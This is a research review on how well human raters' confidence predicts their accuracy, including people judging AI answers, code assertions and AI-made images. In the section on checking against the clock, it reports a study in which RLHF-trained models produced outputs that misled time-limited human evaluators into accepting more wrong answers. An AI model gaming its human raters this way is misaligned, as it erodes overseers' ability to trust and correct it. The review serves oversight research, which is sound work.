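Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested what happens to confidence when most people are wrong. He gave 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa 105 general-knowledge questions with two answer options each. For each question, they chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. He deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people, then sorted the questions by how the students had answered. He defined a clear majority as at least 28 of the 41 students choosing the same option.

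Koriat used a correlation called gamma to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Like the AUC, gamma compares a person's right answers with their wrong ones in pairs, but it ignores ties in confidence. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. A gamma of 0.47 means the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of untied pairs.

| Questions | Number | Gamma | Untied pairs in which the right answer had higher confidence |
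|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 0.47 | 74% |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 38% |
| All questions | 105 | 0.24 | 62% |

On the questions that misled the majority, students were right 23% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69%. Of the 39 students whose results Koriat could compare, 29 were more confident in their wrong answers to these questions than in their right ones. Rechecking the least confident answers to these questions would have caught fewer errors than rechecking answers at random.

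Confidence was also almost useless for detecting errors on the questions without a clear majority, which made up more than half the test. The respectable overall figure of 0.24 came from the questions that most students could answer.

Koriat found the same reversal in both the lower-scoring half of the students, who got 53% of the questions right, and the higher-scoring half, who got 63% right. None of the students was an expert, so the result applies better to people with partial knowledge of a subject than to people who know it well.

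Koriat had seen something similar in the 1970s, when he asked people to match pairs of foreign words with English opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They got 58% right, even though they had never heard some of the languages. They were right 54% of the time when they called an answer a wild guess and 66% of the time when they were surest. But when he used many pairs that most people matched wrongly, they were surer of their wrong matches than of their right ones.

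According to *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence*, people call to mind a few considerations about a question and are confident to the extent that these agree. Asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, someone might think of Sydney's size, its opera house and how often it is in the news. These all favour Sydney, so the wrong answer feels certain. Other people draw on much the same considerations, so the answer that feels most certain to one person is also the one most people give. Koriat (2024) argues more generally, in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, that confidence tracks how reliably someone would make the same choice again, and accuracy only indirectly.

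Consistent with this account, students answered faster when they agreed with the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong, and were more confident in fast answers on every kind of question. Koriat (2011) replicated the finding with judgments about what people saw, so it isn't limited to trivia.

Popularity may not fully explain confidence, though. Koriat compared the 13 misleading questions with 13 others that a similar majority answered correctly. Students were 15.8 percentage points more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one when the popular answer was right, but only 4.8 points more when it was wrong. If confidence depended only on popularity, these gaps should have been about the same. Some students who gave the popular wrong answer may have faintly sensed that something was wrong.

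How much this matters for raters depends on how often most of them would be wrong about an answer. Koriat's 13 questions in 105 can't be used to estimate that because he chose them to mislead. When most raters are wrong, collecting several ratings makes the error harder to notice, because the majority's verdict becomes the reference. The mistaken raters then look accurate and confident, and the one who was right looks like a hesitant rater who made an error.

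### Editors and junior researchers judging research ideas

Much of what people score has no settled answer, unlike general knowledge questions and shape puzzles. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked people to judge the quality of research ideas in management. The raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who gave 384 ratings, and 174 junior researchers, who gave 2,530.

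The raters scored short research pitches, not AI systems' answers. The pitches were based on 120 published articles and included the research question and theory, but not the methods, results, authors or journal. The raters placed each idea in one of four quality tiers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that published the article.

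| | Editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per rater (chance is 25%) | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Average confidence when correct | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when incorrect | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation between confidence and being correct | 0.056 | 0.095 |

The experts' correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. The juniors' correlation was statistically detectable because there were so many ratings, but it would be of little use for picking out errors.

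These figures are weak evidence of poor introspection. When people are only slightly better than chance, many of their correct ratings are lucky guesses. The correlations also pool confidence ratings from different people. If one editor habitually reports a confidence of 4 and an equally accurate colleague reports 3, the difference adds noise unrelated to whether either can sense a mistake.

Journal tier is also a debatable measure of an idea's quality. A good idea may end up in a modest journal because the study was badly done, so a rater who saw only the idea could be right about it and still count as wrong. The experts' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, at 0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But journal tier can't have been pure noise, because a small language model trained on earlier publications predicted it correctly 59% of the time from the same pitches.

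Experts in this study were barely better than juniors at judging which of their own ratings to trust. Asking the experts how well they knew the topic wouldn't have helped, because the correlation between their familiarity with it and the correctness of their ratings was only 0.013.

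## Experiments in which people score AI answers

When people rate their confidence on a test, they judge their own answers. Someone scoring a chatbot gets a finished answer, usually with reasons attached, and often has no answer of their own to compare it with. Checking the reasons can help the rater, but the reasons can also make a wrong answer convincing to someone who would never have thought of it.

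Few researchers have had people score AI answers to learn whether raters notice their own errors. Some never asked raters how confident they were, and others asked how likely the answer was to be right, which isn't the same as asking how confident raters were in their verdicts.

### Guessing whether a chatbot is right

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the percentage chance that each answer was correct. Two hundred people saw multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The other 101 saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers used answer keys to determine which answers were correct, and for the trivia they judged by hand whether each answer matched the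 key.

In the first experiments, 122 of these people saw the models' default explanations. The table shows how well their estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones. It also gives the AUC for the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants couldn't see.

| Questions and model | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
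| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance, which is 0.5. They also thought the answers were more likely to be right than they were. To measure this, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands, found the gap between the average estimate and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps:

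calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap in the band)

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, if someone is 90% confident in each of 20 answers and 12 are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. If they are 60% confident in each of another 20 and 10 are correct, the gap is 10 points, and their overall calibration error is 0.20. People judging GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of about 0.29. The models' own calibration errors were much lower, although both multiple-choice models were also somewhat overconfident.

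The choice of questions may account for part of the 29 points. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who had found chatbots reliable in daily life would have overestimated their accuracy without misjudging any particular answer. This overestimate doesn't affect the AUC.

These AUCs are for answers rather than verdicts, so they don't directly show whether people doubted the verdicts they got wrong, but they suggest a limit on how well people could do so. In the signal detection model, an AUC of 0.59 for answers corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, at which an unbiased rater would get about 56% of verdicts right. Even with perfect introspection, the AUC of that rater's confidence in those verdicts would be only about 0.55.

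Asking people how much they knew didn't identify better judges. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, and the others had 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Length, references and an assertive tone

In later experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

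Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are slightly below those for the default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. An answer could therefore come with "I am sure" even when the model's confidence was low.

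Someone who knew the subject could have learned something from 115 words of argument, but these participants seem to have treated the amount of argument as evidence. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored chatbot answers over three rounds behaved similarly. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

An assertive tone can have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in a cautious, normal or authoritative tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error and used their own verdicts as the reference.

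The crowdworkers marked too few texts as containing a factual error. The share they marked was lower than the researchers' own count by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for normal texts and 22 for assertive texts.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to spot errors in assertive text, which is probably true. The gap between the share of texts that raters flagged and the share in which the researchers found errors was smaller for cautious texts, but this doesn't mean that raters judged those texts well. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in normal ones, although the researchers found fewer. The hesitant tone may have made raters suspicious whether or not a text contained errors. If 30 texts in 100 contain an error and raters flag 25, the gap is only five points, but 15 of the flags could be on texts without errors.

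The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in texts that answered a different request, although they had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general opinion of each text and then marked its errors to match. They gave yes-or-no marks without confidence ratings, so the study can't show whether they had doubts about the errors they failed to mark.

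A later study of medical advice, *But it sounded confident*, found that tone mattered little and that users trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, whether the chatbot's wording was confident or tentative. However, users tended to see both versions as confident, so the tentative wording may have been too subtle to test whether tone matters. The blunt "I am not sure" that Steyvers and colleagues used lowered people's estimates considerably. A hedge probably has to be obvious before readers take it into account.

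### Checking against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited raters with some relevant skill to check AI output. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and an AI system's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

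The reference verdicts came from people who had read the passages without a time limit and, for the programs, from sets of about 34 tests each. The raters judged outputs from two versions of a small language model, without knowing which was which. One was the original, and the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce outputs that people would be likely to approve. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with general preferences between chatbots.

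| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the worst case, the raters' accuracy was below chance. They tried at least as hard with the trained model, since those answering questions used the full three minutes for both versions and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

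Comparing raters with one another wouldn't have exposed all these errors, because raters evidently shared some of them. Two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, but the correlation between raters' verdicts and the truth was only 0.49.

After the training, the people checking answers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. The people checking programs also accepted more wrong outputs, but mostly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence levels as probabilities, because they designed the payments to discourage people from choosing 50%.

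The payments for programs show how strong that incentive was. Raters who were 100% confident in a verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting they didn't know. Claiming certainty paid better on average than claiming 75% whenever the verdict had more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

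Raters who chose 75% were giving up money, so they may have had real doubts about the programs they accepted. But the study reports confidence only for wrong outputs and doesn't compare confidence in right and wrong verdicts, so it can't show how useful those doubts were.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original researchers had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they repaired one of the question-answering set-ups and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that cutting inputs is common in popular training software.

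Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters. The raters did make these errors on these outputs, but the size of the increase may be a poor guide to properly trained models. The dispute doesn't affect the figures from before the training, when the raters already got 31% to 43% of verdicts wrong.

### Programmers who were equally sure when wrong

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 raters judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's result meets a condition. All the raters knew the programming language Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each rater judged ten assertions, half of them correct, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The reference verdicts came from earlier researchers' evaluations, which three members of the team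 reviewed.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or their verdict was right, and there was no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy. Programming experience, Python skill and experience of writing assertions didn't predict accuracy either.

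One function in the study takes two lists and returns the items they share, without repeats. A wrong assertion for it failed to remove repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] and reported an error when the function correctly returned [1]. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 10% noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised that it was right.

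Weak evidence can explain much of this, but probably not all of it. Accepting 74% of correct assertions and 51% of wrong ones gives a d′ of about 0.6. At that level, the confidence of a rater with perfect introspection should separate right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of roughly 0.60, so they should be a little less sure of their wrong verdicts. Assertions that misled nearly everyone could have cancelled out this small difference in confidence.

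Adding a written explanation of the assertion didn't make the programmers more accurate, even when the explanation was exact. When the explanation left out a condition, their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no explanation, but their average confidence was higher (4.25 compared with 3.99). That difference in accuracy could be chance, although the programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. An incomplete explanation is simpler than the code, which may be why it makes people feel they have understood it.

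The researchers also had ten other people think aloud as they judged five assertions each. Intuition played a part in 12 of these 50 verdicts, and seven of the 12 were wrong. One person explained a verdict by saying, "I can't think of how I'm not right." A rater who can't think of how they might be wrong may have overlooked an error, or may have checked everything and found none.

Confidence may also depend on which verdict a person gives. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students judged AI outputs over 962 turns of conversation and called 82% of the outputs perfect. The same student's confidence was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale when they saw minor flaws in an output than when they called it perfect. The study had no reference verdicts, so it gives no error rate. But if people are generally surer when they accept an answer than when they criticise it,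 the flawed answers they wrongly accept will be among their most confident verdicts. An expert who rechecked only the least confident verdicts would then spend much of the time on justified criticisms.

### Real photographs and AI-made ones

Confidence was more informative when people judged pictures. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed each of 136 adults without forensic training 20 images of the kind people submit in disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were real photographs, and six AI image generators produced the other half. For each image, participants chose "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). The correct answer was the image's actual source.

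Excluding "unsure" responses, 35% of participants' answers were wrong, with similar error rates for real and synthetic images. Accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. The 30% is oddly low, since guessing between two options would give 50%. It probably comes from few responses, as the average confidence rating was 5.18, and it may make the rise look steeper than it was.

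This confidence seems less well calibrated than Tan and colleagues say. They converted the seven-point scale into chances of being right, from 50% for a rating of 1 to 100% for a rating of 7. On that conversion, the average rating of 5.18 means 85%, but participants were right only 65% of the time, which is the 20-point gap behind the calibration error of 0.20. Participants' more confident verdicts were more likely to be right, but their confidence was much too high. Even when they said they were completely certain, they were wrong 18% of the time.

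The raters also rarely chose "unsure". They chose it 146 times and got about 900 other verdicts wrong, so most of those errors would have remained even if they had used all 146 on answers they would otherwise have misjudged.

Some of the link between confidence and accuracy must come from the mixture of easy and hard images. Participants recognised 93% of the images from the generator Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Suppose a rater spots an obvious clue in 40 of 100 images, says "certain" and is right about 38 of them. They guess on the other 60, say "not certain" and get 30 right. Their AUC for verdicts is about 0.75, but their confidence doesn't help identify which of the 60 hard images they got wrong. The figures on accuracy by confidence level combine all six generators, so they can't show whether confidence predicted accuracy on the best fakes.

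People's confidence may still be a better guide to their accuracy with photographs than with expert text. People have seen thousands of real cars and receipts, so they can spot garbled lettering or an impossible shadow without knowing anything about image generators. If they find no such flaw, they know that the picture might still be a good fake. But a rater who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug can't tell that a fluent paragraph gives the wrong one, and may not realise that there was anything to check.

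This advantage may not last, because better generators leave fewer visible flaws. On images from the two strongest generators, participants did no better than chance.

### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

An ideal test of how much expertise helps would have experts and non-experts score the same AI answers and rate their confidence in each score. Gong and colleagues collected confidence ratings from editors and junior researchers, but for research pitches rather than AI answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used material closer to the ideal, as five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to the kinds of questions patients ask.

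The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the AI models, with ChatGPT scoring best for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and similarly. This may not mean that they missed the errors, because the physicians rated medical accuracy while the laypeople rated things such as trust and ease of understanding. Laypeople even found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians scored them as more accurate and complete. The groups are also very small, and the comparison is of ratings, not of how sure people were.

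Knowledge of the subject seems to matter most when an answer is incomplete. According to *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students could judge ChatGPT's answers adequately when they knew enough physics; otherwise they had trouble telling a complete answer from one that contained nothing false but missed the main point.

In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), physics students used ChatGPT to solve problems, and experts later checked its answers. The reported false-positive rate of 57% may be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It can't easily be the share of wrong answers that students accepted, because they accepted most of the correct answers but only 47% of answers overall.

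The 20 students in a more recent study, *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), were far more cautious. Each had GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash solve a problem. All 20 solutions were correct, but no student accepted theirs as valid after one reading. Some pointed out that a small early mistake could spoil everything after it. That is a good reason to check, but doubting every solution equally doesn't help someone find the wrong ones. The study included no wrong solutions, so we can't tell whether the students would have doubted those more.

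Experts miss errors as well. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts said how far they agreed with its ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors, missing more than half, and with 10% of the correct ratings. When they did object, the rating was usually wrong. If only one rating in ten had been wrong, though, slightly more than two-thirds of their objections would have been to correct ratings, because there would have been many more correct ratings than wrong ones.

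In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions with and without an AI system's answer. Seeing the answer led them to correct 110 of their 215 wrong decisions and to change 23 of their 521 right ones to wrong ones. These totals don't show whether physicians were more doubtful when the system was wrong. If it was usually right, they could have gained a lot by following it without much thought. By contrast, the mostly non-expert participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were about as accurate as the models whose output they read, because they had little knowledge of their own to add.

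### Where confidence helps and where it doesn't

Working out d′ puts the verdicts in four of these studies on the same scale.

| Raters and what they judged | d′ | Confidence in right and wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues: laypeople, AI answers to test questions | 0.3 | Not measured |
| Kaufman and colleagues: programmers, assertions | 0.6 | No detectable difference |
| Tan and colleagues: laypeople, real and AI-made photographs | 0.8 | Higher confidence went with higher accuracy |
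| *EduPanel*: experts, AI ratings of teaching videos | 1.1 | Agreement with the AI rating, not confidence |

The tasks differ too much to rank the raters. But the programmers and the people judging photographs had similar amounts of evidence, with a difference of only 0.2 in d′, which is unlikely to explain why confidence was informative for only one group.

The kind of error may explain more. Even with the most realistic generator, participants recognised 48.5% of the fakes, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing can often tell that they are. But some of the assertions drew far more wrong verdicts than guessing would, including the one that 90% of programmers wrongly accepted. Those programmers had evidence that pointed the wrong way, as in Koriat's questions that misled most people, and it probably felt no different from good evidence.

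Programmers did better when they could compare an answer with the requirements one by one. One function in the study had to check that three numbers were all integers, and 75% of the programmers noticed that the wrong assertion for it left this out. They could find the omission by going down the list of requirements, but to find the mistake with repeated list items, they had to think of a list that contained repeats. A rater's confidence should be a better guide to accuracy after the first kind of check than after the second, though the study didn't test this.

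Features that make an answer more persuasive seem to increase raters' confidence without making that confidence a better sign of whether they are right. Long explanations had this effect on laypeople, and incomplete explanations had it on programmers. Neither how much laypeople thought they knew nor programmers' years of experience predicted who judged better, although knowing the relevant physics did help students.

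Whether quick verdicts are more accurate depends on the task. With the photographs, participants were right on 72% of their fastest fifth of verdicts, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% of their slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. The fast verdicts usually came when something in the picture gave it away. With the assertions, programmers took 97 seconds on average when they accepted an incorrect one and 123 seconds when they caught it. A company that rechecked its raters' fastest verdicts would therefore find fewer errors than average among the photographs but probably more among the assertions.

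## What happens when scores are checked again

A rater who is sure of a wrong score may still notice the mistake later, after rereading the answer or hearing why a colleague disagrees. Confidence ratings can't show this, because raters give them at the same time as the score. Several researchers have instead had people recheck earlier scores, either their own or someone else's. How many errors they find depends on who does the checking and what they have learned since the first scoring.

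### People who check their own work

In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people who thought aloud while solving statistics problems detected 25 of their 56 errors, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. About half of the detected errors were computational, though this may only mean that about half of all the errors were. Instructions to check the previous step in various ways led people to eliminate nine errors.

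Raters usually can't spot a wrong verdict without returning to the answer they scored, because "correct" and "incorrect" both look ordinary. Extreme values are easier to notice. Anyone who knows that a probability can't be above 1 will see that 1.4 is wrong, even if they don't know which step caused the error.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) studied people reconsidering verdicts similar to a rater's. Eight undergraduates in an introductory proofs course read four short arguments by earlier students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, but only one did. The students read all four, then read them again. Selden and Selden recorded their verdicts at the start and end of each reading, and accepted "unsure" for all but the last.

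| Verdicts (32 in all) | First reading, start | First reading, end | Second reading, start | Second reading, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The results for each argument show that, by the end, the students had reversed four or five of their eight original wrong verdicts but had also reached two or three new ones. The number of wrong verdicts therefore fell by only two. Right verdicts rose by 11, apparently in part because the students also settled some of their doubts.

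Three of the corrections concerned an argument that actually proved the converse (if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n²). One student first called it a proof, tried to rewrite part of it while the interviewer asked her questions, thought hard for 30 seconds, and then said, "I don't think that's a proof." Only two of the eight students had proved the theorem themselves, and only those two said that this argument proved the converse. This fits the claim that judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

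It is hard to say how much of the improvement was self-correction. The interviewer, who taught the students' course, asked what they were thinking and answered their questions, but did not reveal which arguments were proofs. Selden and Selden attribute most of the improvement to these conversations. They had no comparison group of students who reread the arguments alone, as most raters would have to.

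They also describe the first verdicts as no better than chance, because fewer than half of the 32 were right. This is a little harsh, since nine were "unsure" and 15 of the 23 definite verdicts (65%) were right. At least six of the nine unsure verdicts ended up right, so the students who admitted doubts could often resolve them.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave annotators a longer break of at least a month. The four annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and a member of the research team. They read 500 pairs of statements, labelled whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. After the break, they judged whether each of the group's 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label. The reasons were shown with no names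 attached.

Annotators still accepted 1,712 of the reasons they had written themselves (88.6%). In one of the cases they rejected, the text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement said that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotator had called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5, but rejected that reason on review, presumably having noticed that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a maximum of $5. Two of the three colleagues accepted the reason.

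In that case, the annotator who gave the label saw a mistake that most of the others missed. The overall figures can't show how often this happens, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejects every reason they gave for it. Mistakes that annotators miss in their own labels are therefore not counted. The annotators also had help, since they saw everyone else's labels and reasons alongside their own.

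Even specialists who are shown the right answer don't recognise all their errors. In *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry answered difficult multiple-choice questions in their subject. They got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect, which made up about a quarter of their wrong answers. With the rest, they may have failed to see the mistake, or they may have disagreed with the answer key, perhaps rightly. By the end of 2025, the best AI models scored above 90% on the part of the test that developers usually report.

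### Colleagues who overrule each other

In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, annotators objected to fewer of their own reasons than the other annotators did. They didn't stand by 221 of the 1,933 reasons they had written, while a majority of the other three annotators didn't accept 332.

In the published counts for the label "neither", colleagues failed to accept 118 reasons, and the people who wrote them had second thoughts about only 26 of those (22%). The writers also had second thoughts about 35 reasons that their colleagues accepted. If the colleagues were right, people reviewing their own work missed almost four in five of their bad reasons. That share may be too high, because the researchers had picked statements that earlier annotators disagreed about, and some of the 118 reasons were probably defensible.

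Removing the labels that annotators rejected when rechecking their own work raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Removing the labels that their colleagues rejected raised it to 0.69. This larger increase is less impressive than it seems, because removing labels that colleagues dispute is bound to raise agreement.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed a much larger record of 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers over six months. An AI system sorted financial transactions into categories, and the bookkeepers confirmed its choice 71% of the time and corrected it the rest. A correction "survived" if no other bookkeeper later overturned it. The researchers treated each pairing of a bookkeeper and a client as a separate case, because a bookkeeper may know one client's accounts better than another's.

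Sinha and Pandey gave each case a behaviour score based on how long the bookkeeper took, how rarely they revised their decisions and how consistent they were. The researchers found two very different groups among the bookkeepers who rarely revised their decisions.

| | Cases | Behaviour score | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

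The group whose corrections almost never held up when checked again had the better behaviour score. Sinha and Pandey conclude that experts and overconfident novices look alike until someone checks their results, which they call the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers split the groups at 85% survival, so one group had to average well above the other. The lower group's small number of corrections might explain why its average is as low as 5.2%, which the cutoff alone does not explain. About 98.4% of all corrections survived, so bookkeepers overturned only about 2,500 of each other's corrections in six months. If they overturned 95% of the lower group's corrections, that group made at most about 2,650, which is fewer than five per case.

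Sinha and Pandey don't say how they scored bookkeepers who made no corrections. If they counted these bookkeepers as having zero survival, many of the "overconfident" may have been people who approved whatever the system suggested. The behaviour score would be too high for such people, because its measure of consistency rises with long runs of the same decision. Approving everything is a serious failing in a reviewer, but it differs from confidently replacing right answers with wrong ones.

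Sinha and Pandey inferred the bookkeepers' confidence from behaviour and didn't ask them how sure they were, either. A person may decide quickly because they are certain or because they are in a hurry. Sinha and Pandey suggest the lower group scored well because its members weren't deliberating at all. But the formula gives full marks for taking between 30 seconds and five minutes, and only half marks for taking under ten seconds, so very hasty reviewing should have lowered the score.

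A correction's survival is also a doubtful reference verdict. A wrong correction can survive because nobody looks at it again, and a mistaken bookkeeper can overturn a right one. Sinha and Pandey accept that overconfident colleagues may leave a wrong correction in place, but argue that this can't explain so wide a gap between the groups. Their argument depends on the 5.2% figure being reliable. Survival also can't measure false positives, which are the greater worry when people check AI answers, because a bookkeeper who confirms a wrong category makes no correction that could later be overturned.

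Sinha and Pandey also report that survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% however long a bookkeeper had worked with a client. They take this as a sign that knowing when you are right is a stable trait, but survival was so close to 100% from the first week that it could hardly have risen. Both work for Docyt, which makes the system. Their jobs gave them access to records that outsiders rarely see, and perhaps an interest in showing that the system needs fewer human checks.

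A more modest version of their claim is still plausible. That someone seldom changes their mind is no evidence that they are right.

### Errors in the experts' own answer keys

Sometimes an AI model's disagreement exposes a wrong verdict. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and their solutions, from specialists. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system they tested, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

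The specialists knew enough to find these errors, but they looked for them only after seeing a conflicting answer. When the model's answer matched the key, the researchers had no such reason to recheck it, so they could have missed a mistake that a specialist and the model both made. This is unlikely to have happened often with numerical answers that are hard to guess, but two judges can easily agree on a wrong verdict when the only options are "correct" and "incorrect".

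OpenAI found far more flaws in a benchmark that experts had already screened. SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real software bugs, then runs hidden tests to decide whether each fix works. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

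In one problem, the hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", although that name was not in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail the tests.

The 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The real share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362. Checking problems that a model failed is more likely to find tests that reject working code than tests that accept faulty code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

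OpenAI then audited that test as well, and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and two sets of reviewers examined them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 34.1% to be broken. The engineers objected more often than the agents to tests that let incomplete fixes pass, naming this as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

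These were errors in experts' solutions and tests, so they don't show how often non-experts overlook errors in their own scores. But similar errors can distort studies meant to measure this. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 two-option items, and its errors are unrelated to the raters'. A rater who is actually right 90% of the time will disagree with the key on about 14 items, and the key will be wrong on four or five of those. A rater who is right 60% of the time will disagree on 41, and the key will be wrong on three. A flawed key can therefore make good raters look overconfident while hardly changing the results for weak ones.

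Seeing a conflicting answer may also not be enough for non-experts to detect their own errors. The physicists could work out who was right, but the weak students at Cornell couldn't when they saw classmates' better grammar tests.

Models can at least help find likely errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the reasons given for all 878 labels in their data, then ranked the labels from least to most convincing. Of the 100 least convincing, 46 were labels that the annotators who gave them had rejected on review. Ranking the labels by other annotators' votes found 47, and a random 100 would have included about 15. The votes did better over the whole list, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

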